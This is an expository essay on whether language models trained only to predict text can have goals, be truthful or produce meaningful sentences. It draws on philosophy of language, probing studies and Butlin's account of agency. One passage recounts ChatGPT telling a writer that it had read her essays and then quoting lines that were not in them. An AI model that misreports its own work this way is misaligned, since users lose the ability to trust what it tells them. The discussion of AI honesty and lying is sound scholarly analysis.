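# Whether goals and truthfulness can emerge from systems trained only to predict text

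## What a text predictor is trained to do, and what it would mean for it to have an aim

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well which word or part of a word comes next. Nearly every well-known AI system of 2026 was first trained this way, including those that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

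Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about what this first stage of training produces. They dispute whether a network that has learned only to predict can have an aim of its own, and whether anything in such training makes the network's outputs true, or good in some other way, and not just likely. The answers to both questions depend on details of the training procedure that slogans like "just autocomplete" leave out.

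### From text to probabilities

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give its highest probability to "be". The right answer is the token that comes next in the document, so nobody has to label the text.

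The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, 2 bits if it gave 0.25, and infinite if it gave zero. Training aims to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to lower the loss. This raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The other tokens become less probable only because the probabilities must add up to 1, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often penalises bad choices explicitly.

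The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token. To produce text, a few lines of code outside the network pick a token from that distribution, append it to the input and run the network again. The code can pick at random according to the probabilities or always take the most likely token; *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes both methods.

### The broken mirror

Suppose a corpus contains the words "If you smash a mirror" 100 times. In 70 cases the text goes on to promise seven years of bad luck, and in 30 it says that you will have broken glass to sweep up and nothing worse. Nothing earlier in the documents helps to tell which is coming. Treat each continuation as a single token. A predictor that gives the myth 0.7 and the truth 0.3 has an average loss of

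0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits.

A predictor that gives the truth 0.95 and the myth 0.05 has

0.7 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 3.05 bits.

The second predictor is more accurate about mirrors but much worse at predicting the text. The best split is 0.7 for the myth and 0.3 for the truth because of how training updates the weights. If the predictor gives the myth probability p, each text with the myth raises the myth's score, relative to the truth's, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each text with the truth lowers it by an amount proportional to p. These changes cancel when 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, which happens at p = 0.7. More generally, if the network could represent any function, it would reach the lowest possible loss by matching the corpus's next-token frequencies, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*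 (Izzo, 2026) sets out.

So the loss penalises a predictor for favouring the truth wherever the corpus does not. It has no bias towards falsehood either, since if 70 of the texts had stated the truth, a predictor that put 0.95 on the myth would have had the same loss of 3.05 bits. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes a large share of the false facts that models produce to this dependence on frequency. Random sampling from the best mirror predictor produces the myth 70% of the time, and always taking the most likely token, which looks like the more careful setting, produces it every time.

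Low cross-entropy promotes calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that these frequencies are those of the training data. The mirror predictor is perfectly calibrated about what people write, but its 0.7 is not a degree of confidence that the claim about luck is true.

The likely continuation depends on the context. If the preceding page comes from a physics textbook, the truth may well be the likely continuation, and the best predictor will predict it. The same predictor will predict the claim about bad luck if the page is a list of folk sayings.

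### Base models and what survives of them

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. Millière and Buckner call it a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant or agent by post-training. They usually start with supervised learning on example conversations, then train the model on human rankings of its responses. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the results of the model's own outputs. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, post-training teaches models like Anthropic's to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest assistants. Nearly all systems in public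 use have been through it, so a chatbot that pursues a task for hours, or declines to repeat the mirror myth, is poor evidence about prediction alone. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that later training gives a model new functions, much as Play-Doh stopped being a wallpaper cleaner once its makers began to refine it as a toy. If this argument works, it applies to assistants, but the question about prediction alone concerns base models and whatever survives of them after post-training.

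Much of what the base model learned survives post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the other methods of AI development as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) makes the idea exact with a stylised model in which post-training maximises an estimated reward while a second term keeps the network close to the base model. The solution multiplies each token's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives the truth about mirrors a probability of 0.3 and the alternative 0.7. If the reward multiplies the weight of the truth by 20 and leaves the other weight unchanged, the weights become 6 and 0.7, and the probability of the truth rises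 to about 0.90. In this model the preference for truth comes entirely from the reward, while the base model supplies the options and their starting probabilities.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers to competition maths problems with a line break and "Okay". Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, against 75% for a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. When they compared the two versions' probabilities on the same text, the differences were concentrated in the first two tokens. Most of what reinforcement learning had added on these problems was a habit of starting in the right way. They also gave a different opening a similar effect by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in a late portion of the training text, which raised accuracy after the opening "Chicken" from 2.4% to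 37.2%. These results come from small open models on one kind of task, so they don't show that reinforcement learning adds as little everywhere.

The same experiments show that a base model's corpus is no longer only human writing. In that late portion of Olmo's training text, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". The corpus of the base model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also includes tasks and solutions generated from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026) builds instruction-following into the pretraining corpus, so its model can answer in the required format without a second training stage. All of these networks learned by next-token prediction, but some of their good behaviour reflects the choice of training text rather than the prediction objective.

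### Good outputs, inner representations and selection

When people discuss what a model "knows" or "wants", they often conflate claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that a system's outputs happen to be good or true. If 99 documents in 100 give the right boiling point of water, the best predictor gives it too, because that answer is the most common in its training text. It gives the myth about mirrors for the same reason.

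A different claim is that the network contains an internal representation of what is good or true. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test for representations. Researchers first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. They then alter that activity and check whether the outputs change to match, which would show that the network uses the information. Passing both tests doesn't settle whether the network's internal state is a representation, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong about its object. On most naturalistic theories, that capacity depends on the state's function, meaning what selection or learning kept it for.

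A network could also represent truth and use that representation without its outputs becoming any truer. Suppose some internal state marks the bad-luck claim as false. That state would help lower the claim's probability in a physics textbook and raise it in a collection of superstitions, because the network predicts text that fits the document.

The most important claim about aims is that a system selects outputs *because* they are good or true. If a system selects for truth, its output should change when the facts change, even if what people commonly write stays the same. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of counterfactual to define an AI lie as a falsehood that varies strongly with what benefits the speaker and very little with the facts. The paper places GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at the low end of such selection because, by default, its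 sentences were understandable but not optimised for any particular effect in the world.

A goal here is an outcome that a system selects its outputs to bring about. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. On Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, the system must be sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, which is their value as means to later results.

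The fact that a base model's training minimised prediction error doesn't show that the model fails every such test. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does the "redescription fallacy". The loss determines which changes to the network training keeps, but not how the network works internally to predict well. It might use representations, or even something like planning. The mirror example establishes the best predictor's probabilities in one simple case, and anything further has to come from studying trained networks.

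### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is the tendency of a system's statements to be true. Honesty is the match between what a system says and what it internally represents as true or probable. Evans and colleagues call a system undeluded if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is necessarily truthful, but one that believes the mirror myth can honestly repeat it.

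False statements can thus come from mistaken beliefs or from a failure to state correct ones. *Representation Engineering* (2023) classes the first as capability failures and the second as dishonesty. Better knowledge corrects only the mistaken beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test built to measure honesty separately from accuracy, stresses that a model with very accurate beliefs can still be dishonest.

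With random sampling, the mirror predictor is untruthful about mirrors 70% of the time. It is dishonest only if some internal state marks the myth as false. To be lying, as *The MASK Benchmark* defines it, the predictor must also intend the receiver to accept the statement as true, and it is not obvious that continuing a document counts as stating anything to anyone.

Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, since checking a statement against the world does not require a theory of machine belief. They also worry that a developer who rewarded both honesty and a convenient falsehood would end up with a system that believed the falsehood. But truthfulness also has a loophole. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect truthfulness score.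 The benchmark therefore measures informativeness as well.

### Four questions for any system

Whether a given system has goals, or a tendency to truth, depends on how it learned and on what it does afterwards. Four questions bring out the relevant facts:

1. What did training reward?
2. Could the system's outputs affect what it met next in training?
3. What are its outputs reliably good at?
4. What does it do when the likely output and the good or true one differ?

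For a base model the loss answers the first: training rewarded probability placed on the token that came next. The answer to the second is no, and the reason is easy to miss, because a model that generates text does feed on its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on keeping the two phases apart. During training the network receives the real preceding text at every position, whatever it predicted a moment earlier. If it gave bad luck 0.7 and the document went on to broken glass, broken glass is what it sees next. No prediction can serve as a means to anything later in the document. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes the same arrangement as current practice. (Text from one model does end up in the corpora of later ones, but that is a loop between training runs, outside the reach of the updates within any of them.)

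Bachmann and Nagarajan also built a task in which this arrangement makes networks fail. A network is given a graph with several paths fanning out from a start node, and it must write down the path that leads to a given goal node. Because training always showed the correct path so far, the networks learned to read each node off the one before it. They never learned the first step, the only one that requires looking ahead to the goal. Two different architectures failed in this way, though training to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. The task shows that a network can get nearly every token right in training and still miss the one it needs to reach the goal, but one artificial task can't show that prediction never teaches a network to look ahead.

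The third question is about evidence. A system's reliable behaviour across many conditions is a clue to what its training kept. For base models the obvious candidate is matching the corpus. Izzo tested this on the Pythia models, a family of open networks with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, by comparing their predictions with counts of continuations in their training text. The match was almost perfect on a fifth of the test strings, and it generally improved with size and training. The rest included a long tail of large mismatches, some of them on frequent strings whose continuations vary a great deal. Counting is also of limited use because most strings of even moderate length occur only once in the corpus, and a new prompt may not occur at all. The network then has to generalise, and corpus counts no longer determine what it will do. Much of the serious disagreement about base models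 concerns these cases.

The fourth question best separates the hypotheses. When the likely answer is also true, a pure predictor and a system that selects for truth behave identically, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Even a true answer to a trick question may be weak evidence of selecting for truth, since an expert-sounding prompt can make the truth the likely continuation. Cases where the context favours a false answer are more informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues make an argument they call speculative, that scaling up the same training would not remove such answers because a larger model would better predict what people write.

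## The octopus thought experiment: must a speaker have something to communicate?

It is natural to call GPT-3's answer about the broken mirror false. But an answer can be false only if it means something, and some linguists and philosophers deny that a text predictor's outputs mean anything. Sentences have meaning, they argue, because someone has something to communicate, and a predictor has nothing to communicate. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument of this kind with a story about an octopus. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

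### Two islands and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate desert islands. Each finds an old telegraph, and they exchange messages over an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable and listens. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict very accurately how B will reply to anything A writes. But it has never seen the things they write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

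One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well, because such messages mostly serve to keep people company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for B's opinion. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", since B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller remark that A would have discovered the deception at this point if the bear had not killed her.

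O learned much as a base model does. It succeeded when it predicted B's messages, and while it only listened, its predictions had no effect on the messages that came next. It became reliably good at sounding like B. When the likely reply differs from a good one, as with the bear, O can only send the likely one. O has one advantage over a base model, because Bender and Koller stipulate that it has goals, such as wanting company, but on their view it doesn't know what the words are about.

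### From the story to an argument

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that people can use e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. Listeners start from the standing meaning of e, which stays the same from one use to the next. If a friend warns you never to invite two "China trips" to the same party, you use the standing meaning of the words to work out that your friend means people just back from China.

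The argument then runs:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intentions, which concern things outside language.
2. A learner that sees only form has no access to those intentions.
3. So a learner that sees only form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller add that more text would not help. People keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

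The doubtful claim is that form gives no access to intentions. Bender and Koller themselves describe A and B's messages as a projection of the speakers' intentions, and a projection carries information about its source, even though the text doesn't label the intentions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that statistical analysis often recovers variables that nobody wrote into the data. In one early set of word vectors (lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur), the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Bender and Koller concede a similar case for computer code. Java programs often come with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and a learner could conceivably use these to work out what the programs do.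 Bender and Koller add that the learner's developer would have to equip it to recognise the tests.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One completion advised strapping the sticks to your chest and running away. Given "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 failed to produce "eight" in five attempts, and they took the sum to be beyond any pure language model. That prediction has failed, since the base model that Wang and colleagues tested solved most of its competition maths problems when given the right opening word. Learning from text alone evidently doesn't limit a predictor's abilities nearly as much as Bender and Koller expected. Its outputs could still lack meaning if meaning requires the producer to have intentions of its own.

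### Grice's account of speaker meaning

This requirement goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose you want a guest to go home. You could turn off the heating, which would work even if he never guessed your intention. Or you could say "It's getting late", which works because he realises that you want him to leave. On Grice's account, you mean something only in the second case. To mean something, a speaker must intend to influence a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. O's plan to pass for B does not meet this requirement, since it works only as long as A fails to recognise it.

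Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, note that Grice's theory was primarily about what speakers mean, but that he also hoped to explain the meanings of words in the same terms. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether words can have meaning when no speaker means anything by them.

### The 2025 version

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn from what a system can learn to what it produces. They have two premises:

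1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has suitable intentions.
2. Large language models have no such intentions.

To show that intentions are necessary, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have a more sensible interpretation.

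They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and could belong to endlessly many languages, so something has to select the conventions that apply. A speaker who says there is something in the boot may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on whether she is speaking Canadian or British English. The speaker's intention needn't be a conscious thought; it is enough if Sita's concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat".

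Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from how models process text that models lack such intentions. The program that cuts text into tokens gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its input identifies the numbers as standing for words. Models are always trained to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

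The point about "bat" is weak because, as Grindrod explains, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) starts with one vector for each word but then recomputes it from the surrounding words. "Bat" can therefore end up with different vectors in a sentence about a cave and a sentence about a cricket match. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger argument using an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar and word statistics of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. If so, nothing inside the model could determine which language it was using.

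They think outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and consider it useful. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that bats can may well learn something.

### Words with a history

Stone and Stojnić observe that three claims cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaningful outputs require communicative intentions, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the outputs are meaningful. Most of their opponents argue that meaningful outputs require no communicative intention, or only a minimal one.

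Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with a student called Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody. A model's training text has the same kind of history as the sentence Luke read, so having seen only strings of symbols does not stop the model's words from referring.

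Defenders of this view can also respond to the case of English*. Its words have a different history, so a model trained on them would refer to different things than a model trained on English, even if the two had identical weights. Philosophers in this tradition already accept a parallel result for people. In Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its "water" is a different chemical, people who know no chemistry share our beliefs about water but refer to something else when they use the word.

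Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Luke belongs to a speech community, but they leave open whether a model does. They also allow that referring may require a slight, implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasize this point, because Saul Kripke, whose account of names the reply relies on, also required an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, because they intend to use the name differently.

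Grindrod tries to do without the intention, using two existing theories of language. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it, from its consumers, who only pick up the name and the information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. But Evans required speakers to intend to join a naming practice, mainly because that intention settles which of several meanings a word has on an occasion. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation could settle the meaning instead.

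Ruth Millikan's theory relies even less on mental states. On her view, people keep using a word because its use has served speakers and hearers. That is the word's function, and a particular use has meaning if the function helps explain why it occurred. Such a function plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, but according to Grindrod it does help explain a language model's output, because training made the model sensitive to the reasons people use a word where they do.

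Stone and Stojnić point to people who say what they did not intend. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" but comes out with "tennis bat" has still said "bat". A doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In their view, meaning comes from public conventions and the process that selected the words. This would account for Sita as well, since her mental dictionary supplied the word for the animal.

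These cases show that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend. But the doctor and the tennis player are both trying to say something in English, so the cases do not quite show that a sentence can have meaning when its producer intends nothing at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that a speaker needs at least this general intention. But it has little to do with what any particular sentence says, and if it is enough, it is hard to see why the community's conventions couldn't give a sentence its meaning without it. Their argument is still mostly convincing for outputs whose context leaves two readings open.

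Some philosophers look for the missing intention in the people who wrote the training text or designed the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the idea, which they associate with Lederman and Mahowald (2024) and Pepp (2025), that a model's outputs have a derived meaning, as a photocopy of a book does. They answer that a photocopy is meaningful because the copier preserves what the author wrote, whereas nothing guarantees that a model preserves the meaning of its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the designers instead. A thermostat displays a truth about the temperature because its makers built it to do so, and ChatGPT's makers likewise designed it to give true answers. That argument may work for a chatbot, but it is less helpful for a base model, whose training rewards matching the corpus whether or not the corpus is true.

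### Does a predictor register what people intend?

Whether models have communicative intentions of their own is harder to settle. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open, while Stone and Stojnić see strong reasons to think that chatbots have none. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist in.

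A related claim is easier to test. Bender and Koller hold that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot work out other people's intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for signs of the sender's intentions inside six open chat models from four families. In each of the 120 test messages, the sender presented one of 60 objects they had made, such as a birdhouse. Each object appeared in two messages, which were identical except for an opening that showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism.

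Kwon trained a probe on each model's internal activity just before the model replied, using seven pairs of wordings for the opening, and tested it on messages using an eighth. The probe classified every message correctly in all six models, while a classifier based only on which words occurred did no better than chance. When the opening only implied the intention, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or would go into a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier.

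Kwon also probed the base versions of two of the models, and accuracy was 99% in both, as expected if tracking intentions helps prediction. How people reply to a message depends on what they think its sender wanted, so a network that represents what the sender wanted can predict the reply better.

The models were less reliable at acting on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, three of them avoided unwanted feedback in only 57% to 65% of replies, while the other three did so in 82% to 93%. In one of the weaker models, Kwon altered the internal activity along a direction closely tied to the intention, which raised the figure from 65% to 98%. A prompt that stated the intention raised it to 93%, but a vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

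In two models, the intervention also reduced feedback to other senders who had explicitly asked for it, from roughly 80% of replies to roughly 10%. When Kwon contrasted people who wanted support with people who wanted solutions, the probe was right only 71% to 86% of the time, and altering the activity along the learned direction did no better than altering it along random directions. The messages were also mostly templates.

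Even so, the results from the base models count against the claim that form gives no access to intentions. They do not show that a model has communicative intentions itself, since a network can detect that someone wants praise without intending to communicate anything. Telling two wishes apart is also not the same as knowing what a birdhouse is. The vector grounding problem is the question of how the internal states of a model trained only on text could be about birdhouses at all.

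### Meaning without an aim at truth

If words can have meaning without a speaker's intention, the mirror predictor produces meaningful English sentences, and the one about seven years of bad luck is false. Stone and Stojnić think critics of chatbots need the outputs to be meaningful in this way. They describe an exchange in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays, and then quoted lines that weren't in them. Anyone who calls these claims false is taking the words in their ordinary meaning. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right instead, readers can still treat the outputs as English and check them against the facts, so researchers can measure truthfulness in practice under either view.

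Neither result means that the predictor aims at truth. The conventions and history that would make its sentences meaningful would make the myth as meaningful as the truth, and they do not make the truth more probable. Grindrod, who defends the view that the outputs are meaningful, agrees that next-token prediction alone gives a model's internal states no function directed at the world. A model could do just as well at predicting a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

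A communicative intention would not give a system the aim of telling the truth either. A liar can satisfy Grice's account while saying something false, because the liar intends the hearer to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. Training that rewards successful communication might give a system something to communicate, but whether what it communicated was true would depend on what else the training rewarded.

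## An image classifier, an Atari player and GPT-3: which kinds of training produce goals

Bender and Koller's octopus had goals only because they wrote loneliness into its story. If a trained network has goals, the obvious source is its training. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that only some kinds of training can produce goals. He compares AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games, and GPT-3, and concludes that only DQN has goals.

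### Functions without goals

Many philosophers of biology hold the selected-effects theory, on which a part's function is the effect for which selection kept parts of that kind. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why animals still have hearts. A function sets a standard of success, so a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned. A glacier has no function, so it doesn't fail at anything when it stops moving.

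Butlin argues that learning can create functions too, since training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin counts learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

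Parts of a base model can have functions, and the whole model can have the function of predicting text. But a goal must require more than a function, since a heart has a function and no goal.

### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when thought controls it. For an output to be an action, Dretske required that:

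1. internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce that output when it is in those states;
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste and learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already had a state that correlated with red pellets, and the reward connected that state to pecking because of the correlation. The bird meets all three conditions. A thermostat does not, because its makers built in the connection between low temperature and heating.

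AlexNet also meets Dretske's conditions. It was trained to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of internal activity came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training kept the weights that turned the pattern into the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak. A defender of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very simple agent, so Butlin's case depends on finding a difference between AlexNet and clearer examples of agents that is important enough to base a definition on.

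### What the Atari player learns

DQN received the screen pixels, chose a joystick action, and then received the next screen and any change in the score. It had no labels showing the correct action. Its actions also affected which screens came next, so to score well it had to learn how to reach situations where high scores were possible.

It did this by Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, the algorithm moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

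R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a hypothetical game, the player can grab a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, or open a door, which gives no reward but leads to a room with a chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Here γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0 and, for simplicity, each update corrects the whole error.

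- Grabbing the coin gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for the coin becomes 1.
- Opening the door for the first time gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for the door stays at 0.
- Opening the chest gives 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for the chest becomes 10.
- Opening the door again gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the door becomes 9.

From then on the system prefers the door to the coin, although the door itself has never produced any reward. Such systems do some exploring because they have to try actions that don't currently look best to learn this. The door's value of 9 is instrumental value, which it gained when credit for the chest passed back to the action that made the chest available.

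A predictor trained on records of people playing the same game, 70% of whom grabbed the coin, gets the lowest loss by matching those records, so it gives the coin a probability of 0.7 and the door 0.3. If it always chose the most likely action, it would take the coin and earn 1 point per game. If the chest's contents were cut to half a point, the Q-learner would lower its estimate for the door to 0.45 and switch to the coin. The predictor's probabilities would stay the same unless its training records changed.

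Butlin bases a definition of agency, the "instrumental view", on this difference. An agent is a system whose choice of output depends on its input, in at least some cases, because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction. Butlin intends the same condition as an account of goals, so all agents and only agents have them.

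Butlin thinks a system can be an agent without representing the consequences of its actions. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then favours actions with higher averages. It never stores which state an action leads to, but Butlin counts it as an agent because those consequences still affected the totals. A robot whose programmers gave it an efficient route through a maze isn't an agent, since it learned nothing. Nor is a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choice it faces next.

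### GPT-3 and the copy of an agent

GPT-3's original training resembled AlexNet's more than DQN's, because the feedback specified the correct output and no output affected any later input. Butlin concludes that foundation models (Butlin's term for base models) are not agents, because they could not have learned to produce one output for the sake of later ones. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also denies that predicting text is a goal.

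When people use GPT-3 to write, its outputs do become inputs, and Butlin acknowledges that the ability to choose words for what they make possible later would then be useful. But a system doesn't acquire an ability just because it would be useful. According to Butlin, to choose words this way, a system must have had training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and it needs some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. By the same reasoning, DQN remains an agent if engineers stop its learning and let it play with fixed weights, because its choices still result from that kind of training.

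A predictor could still be a large part of an agent. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluates the resulting conversations and chooses its reply on that basis. The predictor would serve as the chatbot's model of the environment, but the chatbot would also need the evaluation step, which GPT-3 lacks. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with such models can even act for reasons.

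Suppose engineers record everything that a trained DQN does and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy may play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. DQN learned to make certain moves because they helped it get a high score, and that is why those moves appear in the records. But the copy's own training did not depend on whether a move helped the score.

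In the game with the chest, a Q-learner that has finished exploring always opens the door, so a predictor trained on its records gives the door a probability close to 1. If someone emptied the chest and both systems went on learning, the Q-learner would soon change its choice. The predictor would go on opening the door until someone gave it new records. A base model is in much the same position as this predictor, since the people who wrote most of its training text were pursuing goals as they wrote. (Whether imitating such people could give it goals in some other way is a separate question.)

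### Does the past matter?

If engineers freeze the weights of DQN and a perfect copy, the two networks will behave identically. On Butlin's account, DQN has goals and the copy does not, which many people will find hard to accept. Philosophers discuss the problem using "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would open the fridge when hungry and look in the cupboard if the fridge was empty. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, since he has never learned anything.

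Butlin looks to a system's past mainly because it is hard to separate AlexNet from DQN by what happens at the moment of choice. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is persuasive only if you already think that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. If you are more confident that swampman is an agent despite having no past, you could give up that distinction, or draw it by changing the game and seeing whether the system finds another route to a high score.

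The disagreement is partly about what a theory of goals is for. Butlin wants to know which standards apply to a system's behaviour, so that a move can count as a failure, and says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system's training history is a sensible place to look for such standards, as a heart's evolutionary history is. But someone who wants to predict what a system will do next needs to know its present dispositions, however it acquired them. For that purpose, the fact that next-token training never rewarded steps towards later results is good evidence, though not proof, that a base model won't pursue such results.

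Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also make an agent's history essential, but set a stricter standard. They require that what an agent does always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. They conclude that language models are not yet agents. They also deny that a Mars rover is one, because it isn't up to the rover whether it explores. The same reasoning would seem to exclude DQN, which didn't choose whether to play Atari games. So their agreement with Butlin about GPT-3 supports Butlin's view less than it appears to.

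### More than one function, more than one frame

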